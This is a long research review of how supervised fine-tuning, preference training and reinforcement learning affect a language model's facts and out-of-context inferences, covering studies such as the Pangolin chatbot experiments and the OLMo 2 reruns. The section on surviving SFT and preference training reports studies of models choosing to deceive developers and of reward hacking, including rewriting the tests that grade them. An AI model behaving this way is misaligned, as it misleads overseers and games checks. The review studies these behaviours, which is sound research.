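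Before reinforcement learning, the first mistake concerned a fact from the prompt in 86% of the failures examined, and it typically came early in the chain. Afterwards, 70% of first mistakes concerned a remembered fact, and they typically came near the end. This change suggests that the model had become much better at using the prompt and moving from one fact to the next, which left recall as the main obstacle.

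Chains made only of remembered facts would better test parametric knowledge. After SFT on such chains, the model answered 94% of familiar ones correctly but only 3.7% of those with a new relationship. Cheng and colleagues evaluated reinforcement learning on the mixed chains, so it is unclear whether rewards would fix this failure.

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, report a larger advantage for reinforcement learning on multiple-choice medical questions. They built the questions from paths through a database of medical facts. One copy of Qwen3 14B was trained with SFT on 24,660 questions, each needing one to three facts. Another was trained with SFT on 19,660 of them and then with GRPO on the remaining 5,000, with rewards for the right answer and for mentioning the entities on the path. The first copy scored 75.95% and the second 83.62%. The second copy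 led by 7.5 points on four-fact questions and 11.1 points on five-fact questions, although neither copy had trained on paths that long.

This comparison uses the same number of questions for both methods, but SFT adjusted only a small add-on, while reinforcement learning adjusted the whole model. It lacks a baseline that applies SFT to all the weights. In an 8-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning limited to the add-on scored 66.75%, below the 70.86% of SFT alone.

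Path length may also be a poor measure of how many facts a model combines. The trained model scored highest on the five-fact questions, at 89.33%. In one published example, the path from a bone cancer to an anabolic steroid runs through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide. The model chose the right option without mentioning either one, by reasoning that steroids can harm a pregnancy.

Kansal and Jha argue that RLHF and DPO are poorly suited to this kind of task because they reward final outputs and not the process that led to them, but they did not train a model with either method. Their own results weaken the argument, since rewarding only the final answer raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70.86% to 79.46%, about three quarters of the gain from the full reward. A reward for outcomes can evidently improve chaining when it identifies the right answer. Human raters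 would also have to identify the right answer, and checking a chain of five medical facts is harder than checking one.

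## Does later training change what a model infers from facts it saw only in training?

Suppose some of a model's training documents describe a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, which answers every question in German. After training, a tester could check the model's recall by asking which language Pangolin uses. To test for out-of-context inference, the tester instead tells the model that Pangolin has been asked about the weather and lets the model write the reply. The prompt doesn't mention German, and no training example showed Pangolin speaking it, so a model that replies in German must have acted on the description it had stored.

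### The founding experiments

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested seven such chatbots, each with its own rule, like giving the opposite of an adjective or a country's calling code. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach the descriptions to pretrained GPT-3 and LLaMA models that had no instruction tuning or RLHF. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model followed the right rule without writing out any reasoning.

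| Fine-tuning data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One description per chatbot, repeated 300 times | at most 6% |
| 300 paraphrases of each description | 17% |
| Paraphrases, plus examples of three other chatbots at work | 37% |

Recalling the descriptions was much easier, and even the smallest models learned to do it well. Success varied widely around the 37% average. GPT-3 always succeeded with a chatbot that repeats one fixed sentence, and it gave the right antonym 70% of the time, but it never answered in German as Pangolin. In a harder test, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two documents. The best average was 9%, yet with one wording GPT-3 answered most of the German questions in German, so a result from a single prompt can be badly misleading.

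In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), the training data never stated the fact being tested. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337", using only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked directly, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. In another task, the training data contained only the results of coin flips. The researchers could tell a 70% coin from an 80% one by the probabilities that 22 of 24 fine-tuned models gave for the coin's bias. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, but both were unreliable on the harder ones.

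GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were chat models already trained with RLHF, so preference training doesn't prevent a model from drawing inferences from facts it learns afterwards. The experiment had no matching model trained with SFT alone, so it can't show whether RLHF made these models better or worse at such inferences. It also doesn't show what happens to inferences from facts that a model learned before RLHF, which is the usual order for facts from pretraining.

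### Rewarding the inferred behaviour

Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on documents describing chatbots, then used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train it to write film reviews as one of them, Pangolin. A program gave up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 points for writing in German. The prompt never mentioned German. After 500 steps, the model wrote in German 88% of the time and earned an average of 9.16 points. A control model, whose documents left out Pangolin, never learned to write in German, and its average stayed at about 0.95.

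The documents evidently made German likely enough for the model to try it, and the reward then made it common. This fits the earlier evidence that rewards amplify answers a model already produces occasionally. It doesn't show that the model became better at inference, because the reward directly trained it to write in German. Narwhal, a chatbot described in the documents as speaking Spanish, is a better test because it received no rewards. The model's use of Spanish as Narwhal rose only from 0.01% to 0.15%.

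The researchers concluded that the model ignored the descriptions after reinforcement learning, because it also began to use German when responding as other chatbots. But its use of German increased at least ten times more for Pangolin than for the others. The model may still have been using Pangolin's description, or it may have learned from the reward to link the name with German.

### What survives SFT and preference training

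Later studies have trained models on documents about how AI systems behave, then tested whether the models act the same way. The inference they test is similar, going from "AI assistants do this" and "I am an AI assistant" to "I do this".

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining text about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them *misaligned*, such as deceiving its developers. A model with ordinary pretraining text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about AIs that behave well, which made up about 1% of the text, reduced this to 9%. These documents covered the same scenarios as the test, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on textbook-based questions that the documents did not cover.

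All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on the good examples 9%, a gap of 25 points, down from 36 before SFT and DPO. Documents about badly behaved AIs at first raised the misalignment rate from 45% to 51%, but after SFT and DPO the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The main results combine the two stages, so they don't show what DPO added to SFT. The team left reinforcement learning to future work.

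Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to comparing SFT with RLHF in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They trained copies of a pretrained Claude Haiku model on documents claiming either that Claude always does this or that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without giving examples of it. In tests with a few solved examples in the prompt, the "always" documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the "never" documents lowered it to 2.9%.

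The team then gave the copies different kinds of further training, including SFT on example conversations and reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless replies. The reinforcement learning used rewards from a preference model, with no SFT beforehand. Both methods removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviours, such as rewriting the tests that grade a program. Milder effects survived reinforcement learning more often than SFT. For instance, the "never" documents still reduced reward hacking after reinforcement learning but had no effect after SFT.

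The same difference appeared when the models had to answer immediately, which is the strictest test of out-of-context inference. After reinforcement learning, but not after SFT, the documents still changed how often a model agreed with a user's politics. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because SFT trains on text from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning trains on the model's own replies. Training on fresh samples from the model also reduced forgetting in the experiments on mathematics and instruction-following.

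This is the best available evidence on how human feedback affects out-of-context inference, and it favours RLHF over SFT. But the study compared SFT alone with reinforcement learning alone, and the researchers expect that using both in sequence would weaken the effects further. They call the results preliminary, and some of the surviving effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

### SFT and correctness rewards compared directly

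In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with RL that rewarded correctness, using the same invented facts for both. Their documents describe a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs according to a charter. The charter has rules about skill, workload and whose turn it is, but never mentions price. The researchers trained a pretrained Gemma model on these documents and added the resulting weight changes to the public instruct version.

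They next trained the model to assign crews, using only cases in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. One copy was trained with SFT and another with GRPO. In the test cases, the charter's choice was not the cheapest crew, so the model's answers showed which criterion it was using. After SFT, the model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model that had not been trained on text about the charter. After GRPO without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.

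One possible reason is that finding the lowest price takes a single comparison, while the charter requires several checks. If a model that answers immediately succeeds more often by comparing prices, GRPO will mostly reinforce that method. No experiment has tested this explanation. In a version with written reasoning, the model already followed the charter somewhat more than the control did, and 256 steps of GRPO slightly reduced the difference. The model often reasoned with ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting its phrases, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

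SFT can have the same effect if some of its examples favour price over the charter. After SFT on 8,192 examples that fitted both criteria, a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter in 90% of the test cases. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured price cut this to 13%. Yet the two versions gave almost the same answers to questions about the charter and about whether they preferred rules to profit.

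SFT on examples of some rules also did little to help the models apply the others. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, training on text about the charter raised GLM's accuracy on the other two from 19% to 53%, but a Gemma model's only from 26% to 37%. In a second invented world, about a programming language called Python 4, the models applied the rules that the examples didn't demonstrate less often after SFT than before.

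Most of these results come from single training runs, and the comparison of SFT with GRPO used one model. Baines and colleagues also did no preference training of their own, so they can't show whether RLHF would resemble SFT or GRPO here.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* still affected a model after SFT and RL that rewarded correct answers in mathematics, code and question answering. The model was about the size of o4-mini and received no safety training. The documents still affected its answers to the original two-option questions, though less than in the smaller models. In more realistic conversations and tasks, however, documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs led to similar behaviour on most tests. In conversations, the model generally behaved as well or better with either set than with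 neither. The documents had apparently made the model more sensitive to the subject without making it adopt the behaviour they described.

### Lost, hidden or stronger?

Later training could affect an out-of-context inference in three ways. The model might lose the ability to make it, keep the ability but stop acting on it, or make it more readily. A lower rate of German replies from Pangolin fits either of the first two. Several tests together can help to separate them:

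| Test | Inference lost | Behaviour trained away | Inference stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which language Pangolin uses | right or wrong | right | right |
| State Pangolin's rule in the prompt | German | often not German | German |
| Leave the rule out, ask for Pangolin's typical reply and draw many samples | almost no German | some German | more German than before |
| Test other chatbots whose rules earned no reward | rules not followed | depends on what training discouraged | rules followed more often |

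The second test shows whether the model still can and will answer in German. If it does so only when the prompt states the rule, it has either forgotten the fact or stopped drawing the inference, and the first test shows which. Every test also needs a control model that was never trained on the documents, since later training might make any model use more or less German.

Later training seems to have stopped the models from following the charter without making them forget it, because they could still describe it. But Baines and colleagues note that the reasoning model may have forgotten some of the rules instead of ignoring them. A model that correctly answers a few questions about the charter may still be unable to apply all of it.

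Another experiment by Hu and colleagues shows more clearly that SFT can hide an effect of earlier training. After SFT for helpfulness, models trained on documents saying that Claude always hacks rewards rarely reasoned about reward. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning that accepted both honest and reward-hacking solutions. All the models began to hack more, but those trained on the documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others. Something they had learned from the documents must have survived SFT, even though it no longer showed in their behaviour.

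Later training can also strengthen an inference. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 19,000 documents claiming that, when asked ethical questions, models that hack rewards favor *consequentialist* answers, which judge an action by its results. They then used GRPO on coding problems to teach the model to hack rewards. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone, but together they made consequentialist answers much more common. The coding rewards had nothing to do with ethics, so the model must have combined what it had read with what it had learned to do.

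The same method failed when the documents contradicted an association the model already had. Reward hacking tends to make models misbehave in other ways, and Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this by training a model on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model seemed to adopt this belief. It passed tests adapted from *Believe It or Not* (2025), which check whether a model applies a new belief in related situations and defends it in debate. But after learning to reward hack, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model can therefore express a belief consistently before reinforcement learning without that belief having the expected effect afterwards.

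### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare SFT alone with SFT followed by human feedback on out-of-context inference. An experiment could train a pretrained model on documents about several hundred invented chatbots, companies and towns. The documents should describe each one in many paraphrases and state its facts in both orders, because of the reversal curse. They needn't look realistic, since *Believe It or Not* found that clear and consistent statements matter much more than realism. A second copy of the model would train on documents about a different set of inventions, so that each copy could serve as the other's control.

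Both copies would then go through the same ordinary SFT, with no mention of the invented facts. From each SFT checkpoint, the researchers would train four versions:

- one with more SFT
- one with DPO
- one with RLHF
- one with correctness-rewarded RL

All four should use the same prompts and a similar number of updates, and the training should again not mention the inventions. The researchers would repeat each run with several random seeds and run the tests in the table above on every version, with and without written reasoning. They would also test the shared SFT checkpoint, to separate the effect of each method from that of the earlier training. Teaching some of the facts only after the last stage would show whether a method changes the model's ability to draw new inferences, as well as whether the model keeps old ones.

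The experiment would need many invented facts, because several questions about one chatbot don't count as independent evidence. If a model follows about 40% of the rules, the difference between two versions tested on 200 chatbots has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, treating their results as independent. The gap would then have to be at least about 10 points to be distinguishable from chance. With 800 chatbots, a gap of 5 points would be enough.

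If training on the model's own replies is what preserves these inferences, the RLHF version should keep more of them than the version with extra SFT, and the DPO version, trained on fixed pairs written by other models, should do no better than extra SFT. If the charter results are typical, the version trained with correctness rewards should still state the facts but act on them less often, at least where the rewarded tasks offer an easier way to succeed.

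## Why do so many studies of model knowledge stop before the later training stages?

Much of what researchers know about facts in language models comes from models that had no preference training. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced LAMA, a test that turns facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ____". They gave it to six pretrained models without fine-tuning them. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tried altered versions of the test on five of the same models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, a method for rewriting single facts in a model's weights, and tested it on two pretrained models. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then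 fine-tuned them to answer questions.

The table lists these four studies and five later ones. They are well-known examples and do not cover the whole field. Research on sycophancy, for instance, usually starts from finished chatbots.

| Study | Models | Last stage reached | Stages compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroni and colleagues (LAMA) | BERT, ELMo and others | pretraining | no |
| *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* | BERT, ELMo, Transformer-XL | pretraining | no |
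| *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (ROME) | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | pretraining | no |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | small models trained from scratch | SFT | only ways of combining pretraining and SFT |
| *The Reversal Curse* | GPT-3, Llama; GPT-4 in one test | SFT; RLHF for GPT-4 | no |
| *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* | a pretrained PaLM 2 model | SFT | only amounts and kinds of SFT |
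| *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* | Llama 2 7B and others | SFT | only kinds of SFT data |
| *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* | versions of Llama 3.1 8B and others | finished instruct models | pretrained against later versions |
| Calderon and colleagues (WikiProfile) | 13 Gemini, GPT and Gemma models | finished models | no |

None of the nine studies compares an SFT checkpoint with the same model after preference training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* comes closest, but its SFT and instruct models came from different developers. The three oldest studies could hardly have made this comparison, because almost no models trained on human feedback were available at the time. Papers rarely explain why they stop at a particular training stage, so the reasons for the later studies are partly inferred.

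### The belief that pretraining settles the facts

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a pretrained 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models, and rated its answer as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4 and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports that even examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, can make a pretrained model perform well as an assistant.

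LIMA shows that a model needs few examples to become an assistant that people like. It is weak evidence about recall, because people often miss factual errors. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) show that a preferred model can be much less accurate. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% right on a mathematics test and the other got 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time. In other runs, formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more.

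They also wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. SFT on multi-step questions, none of which concerned these events, raised the model's accuracy on direct questions from 8% to 32%. If the model had never seen the events, the extra correct answers must have been good guesses. The artist with the most-streamed song of 2023, for example, is fairly easy to guess. A model's knowledge score can therefore rise after later training even if the model hasn't stored the facts being tested.

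*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also challenges the idea that later training makes only superficial changes. It separated those changes from the rest and found that a pretrained model with only the superficial ones did worse than the fully trained model on school mathematics and TruthfulQA, though neither test isolates recall.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame much of the dispute on vague terms and offer a measure instead. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

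$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\,\{\text{length of program } P : P \text{ scores at least } \delta \text{ on } T \text{ when it can use } \theta\}$$

The program used to adapt a model to a task can contain training examples, weight changes or a prompt. If a short program is enough, the model already held most of what the task needs. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to get strong results from a pretrained model. Reaching a pretrained model's best performance could take megabytes or gigabytes, but after later training the same models needed far shorter programs. Later training had made their existing abilities much easier to use.

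The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions. Applying the measure to recall would be harder, because a program can simply contain the answers. At 20 bits per answer, 151 kilobytes would hold about 60,000 answers, over four times the number of questions in PopQA.

The hypothesis may well be right about where most facts come from, but the later stages are still worth studying because a model can store a fact and fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues expect improvements in recall to come partly from post-training. The LIMA experiment and the main experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues also stopped at SFT, so even the debate about later training has largely left out preference training.

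### Tests and tools built for pretrained models

LAMA suits models that fill in missing words. Petroni and colleagues had each model rank about 21,000 single-token candidates for each gap, which excluded every fact with a longer answer. They also left out the first GPT, because its vocabulary had no capital letters, and GPT-2, because OpenAI had not released the large version. The 2021 review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* calls LAMA one of the most widely used tests of its kind and notes that BERT's accuracy dropped sharply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement.

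A chat model may do badly on a sentence-completion test because later training taught it to answer questions instead. It can continue an unfinished sentence sensibly without stating the fact being tested. A fairly simple solution is to add a version of each item that ends in a question, as Calderon and colleagues did.

Other methods need access to the weights, so outsiders can't apply them to GPT-4. One example is ROME, which relies on *causal tracing*. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes causal tracing as a way to locate facts inside large pretrained models. The need for weights explains why researchers avoid closed models, but it doesn't explain why they avoid preference training, since many chat models have public weights.

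Experimental control is a better reason. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch because a model pretrained on the web might have seen the test questions. Raghavendra and colleagues chose pretrained models because developers had probably already trained the instruct versions heavily on the same tasks. They also report that the instruct version of Llama 3 8B did poorly in the experiment on news events, which they attribute to its training to refuse.

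### Missing checkpoints and the cost of reinforcement learning

To measure what preference training does, researchers need the model from just before that training. Developers of closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 offer only the finished version, and even open developers don't publish everything. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the Allen Institute's later training for OLMo 2 1B. They found that the institute had not published the starting checkpoint for its logged SFT run or the logged settings of its reinforcement learning runs. The names of those reinforcement learning runs include learning rates of $7\times10^{-7}$ and $9\times10^{-7}$, but the published commands use $5\times10^{-7}$.

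Reinforcement learning also takes more hardware than SFT. Banaei and colleagues needed 16 GPUs for it and eight for SFT, even with a model of only a billion parameters. In the last stage, the model wrote 768 answers at each of 2,604 steps, or about 2 million in all. But this is little compute for anyone who can pretrain a model. Tice and colleagues, who stopped at DPO, used about 20,000 GPU-hours for each pretraining run.

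Comparing published checkpoints requires no training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) compared such checkpoints on one machine with eight GPUs, and downloading the models took most of the time.

Reinforcement learning can also be unstable, so the result may depend on where a run stops. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an Olmo 3 7B model while it learned to write code by reinforcement learning. They tested whether it could find the right pairing among ten listed in the prompt. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps.

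### Two kinds of mistaken conclusion

Findings about early stages may not apply to deployed models. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each invented person only one biography, the models memorised the text but could rarely answer questions about it, however the researchers fine-tuned them. A companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports accuracy of 9.7% with one biography per person and 96.6% with five that differed in wording and sentence order. The experiment tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show that all later training would fail to make such facts usable. Reinforcement learning may fail too, because it has little to reinforce when correct answers are rare, but that is still a prediction.

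Measuring tools can also become less accurate as a model is trained further. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict the right answer from a model's hidden states. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one on a pretrained model and applied it, unchanged, as the model went through reinforcement learning on code. The probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. When they retrained it at each checkpoint, its accuracy fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the apparent drop came from using an outdated probe.

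The opposite mistake is to compare finished models and credit reinforcement learning with the difference. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave four public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B the same kind of pairing test. In 400 trials, the pretrained model failed 194 times, the SFT model 58 times, the DPO model 49 times and the final model 48 times. SFT accounted for 136 of the 146 failures removed, but someone who tested only the first and last checkpoints might attribute the whole improvement to reinforcement learning. The test concerns information in the prompt, not parametric knowledge, and the researchers warn that it can't isolate the effect of one training objective.

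When two finished models differ in size, the effect of size could also easily be mistaken for an effect of later training. In Calderon and colleagues' results, the smallest Gemma 3 model had encoding failures on 85% of the facts and the largest on 23%.

### A controlled rerun of OLMo 2

The Allen Institute now publishes checkpoints from every stage of training, along with most of the data and code. Banaei and colleagues used them to study whether it is possible to tell from a model that a particular document was in its training data. Their experiment also shows what happens to traces of pretraining text during later training.

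They built 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly research papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange (a group of question-and-answer sites). The two documents in each pair had similar length and difficulty and usually came from the same source. They inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. The control was the model from one of the institute's own runs. The treated model trained on the same data in the same order, except that the inserted documents replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks.

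The researchers then trained both models with the public recipe, using the same data, data order and random seeds. The recipe consists of SFT on about 862,000 examples, DPO on about 372,000 preference pairs, and two stages of RL that rewards correct answers, one on mathematics and instructions and the other on mathematics alone.

Let $L(d)$ be the average log-probability per token that a model gives to document $d$. The effect of inserting a document is the average over pairs of

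$$\big[L_{\text{treated}}(d_{\text{in}})-L_{\text{control}}(d_{\text{in}})\big]-\big[L_{\text{treated}}(d_{\text{out}})-L_{\text{control}}(d_{\text{out}})\big]$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the inserted document and $d_{\text{out}}$ its partner. Subtracting the partner is essential. Research papers that the researchers held out also became more probable, by 0.042, because the treated model had seen many similar papers. Inserting a particular paper added only another 0.023.

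The table covers 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. One document from each pair was inserted once. *AUC* is the chance that the score separating the two models is higher for a random inserted document than for a random held-out one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| After | A100 GPUs | Effect per token | Share of original effect | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 16 | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 |
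| SFT | 8 | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 |
| DPO | 8 | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 |
| RL, first stage | 16 | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.700 |
| RL, second stage | 16 | 0.0197 | 89% | 0.699 |

An effect of 0.0221 means that insertion made each token about 2.2% more probable. SFT reduced the effect by 30%, and DPO reversed most of that reduction. DPO can't have taught the documents again, because the researchers excluded any that overlapped with the later training data. DPO seems to have magnified differences of every kind, since the spread between pairs grew even more than the average effect. This would explain why AUC fell while the effect rose. Reinforcement learning then changed very little.

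The effects for individual pairs changed more than the averages suggest. Their values before SFT and after DPO had a correlation of only 0.34, so the documents with the strongest effects before SFT were often not the ones with the strongest effects after DPO. Even so, the later stages removed less than continued pretraining did. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of the 23,852 pretraining updates lost at least 79% of their peak effect before SFT began, and what remained may have been the most durable part.

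This is good evidence that SFT, DPO and correctness-rewarded RL leave most traces of pretraining text in place, at least in one small model, but it is only indirect evidence about facts. A model can assign a slightly higher probability to a document and still be unable to answer any question about it, as the invented biographies showed. The researchers also added the analysis of later training after settling their original plan, and they trained no version with extra SFT in place of DPO. The training recipe did not include reinforcement learning on human preferences.

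Banaei and colleagues plan to release the treated model's checkpoints, including those from later training. Anyone could then write closed-book questions about the 1,600 inserted Wikipedia pages that were new to the model, and test both models on them after each stage. The treated model would probably answer few correctly, because it is small and saw each page only once, in one wording.
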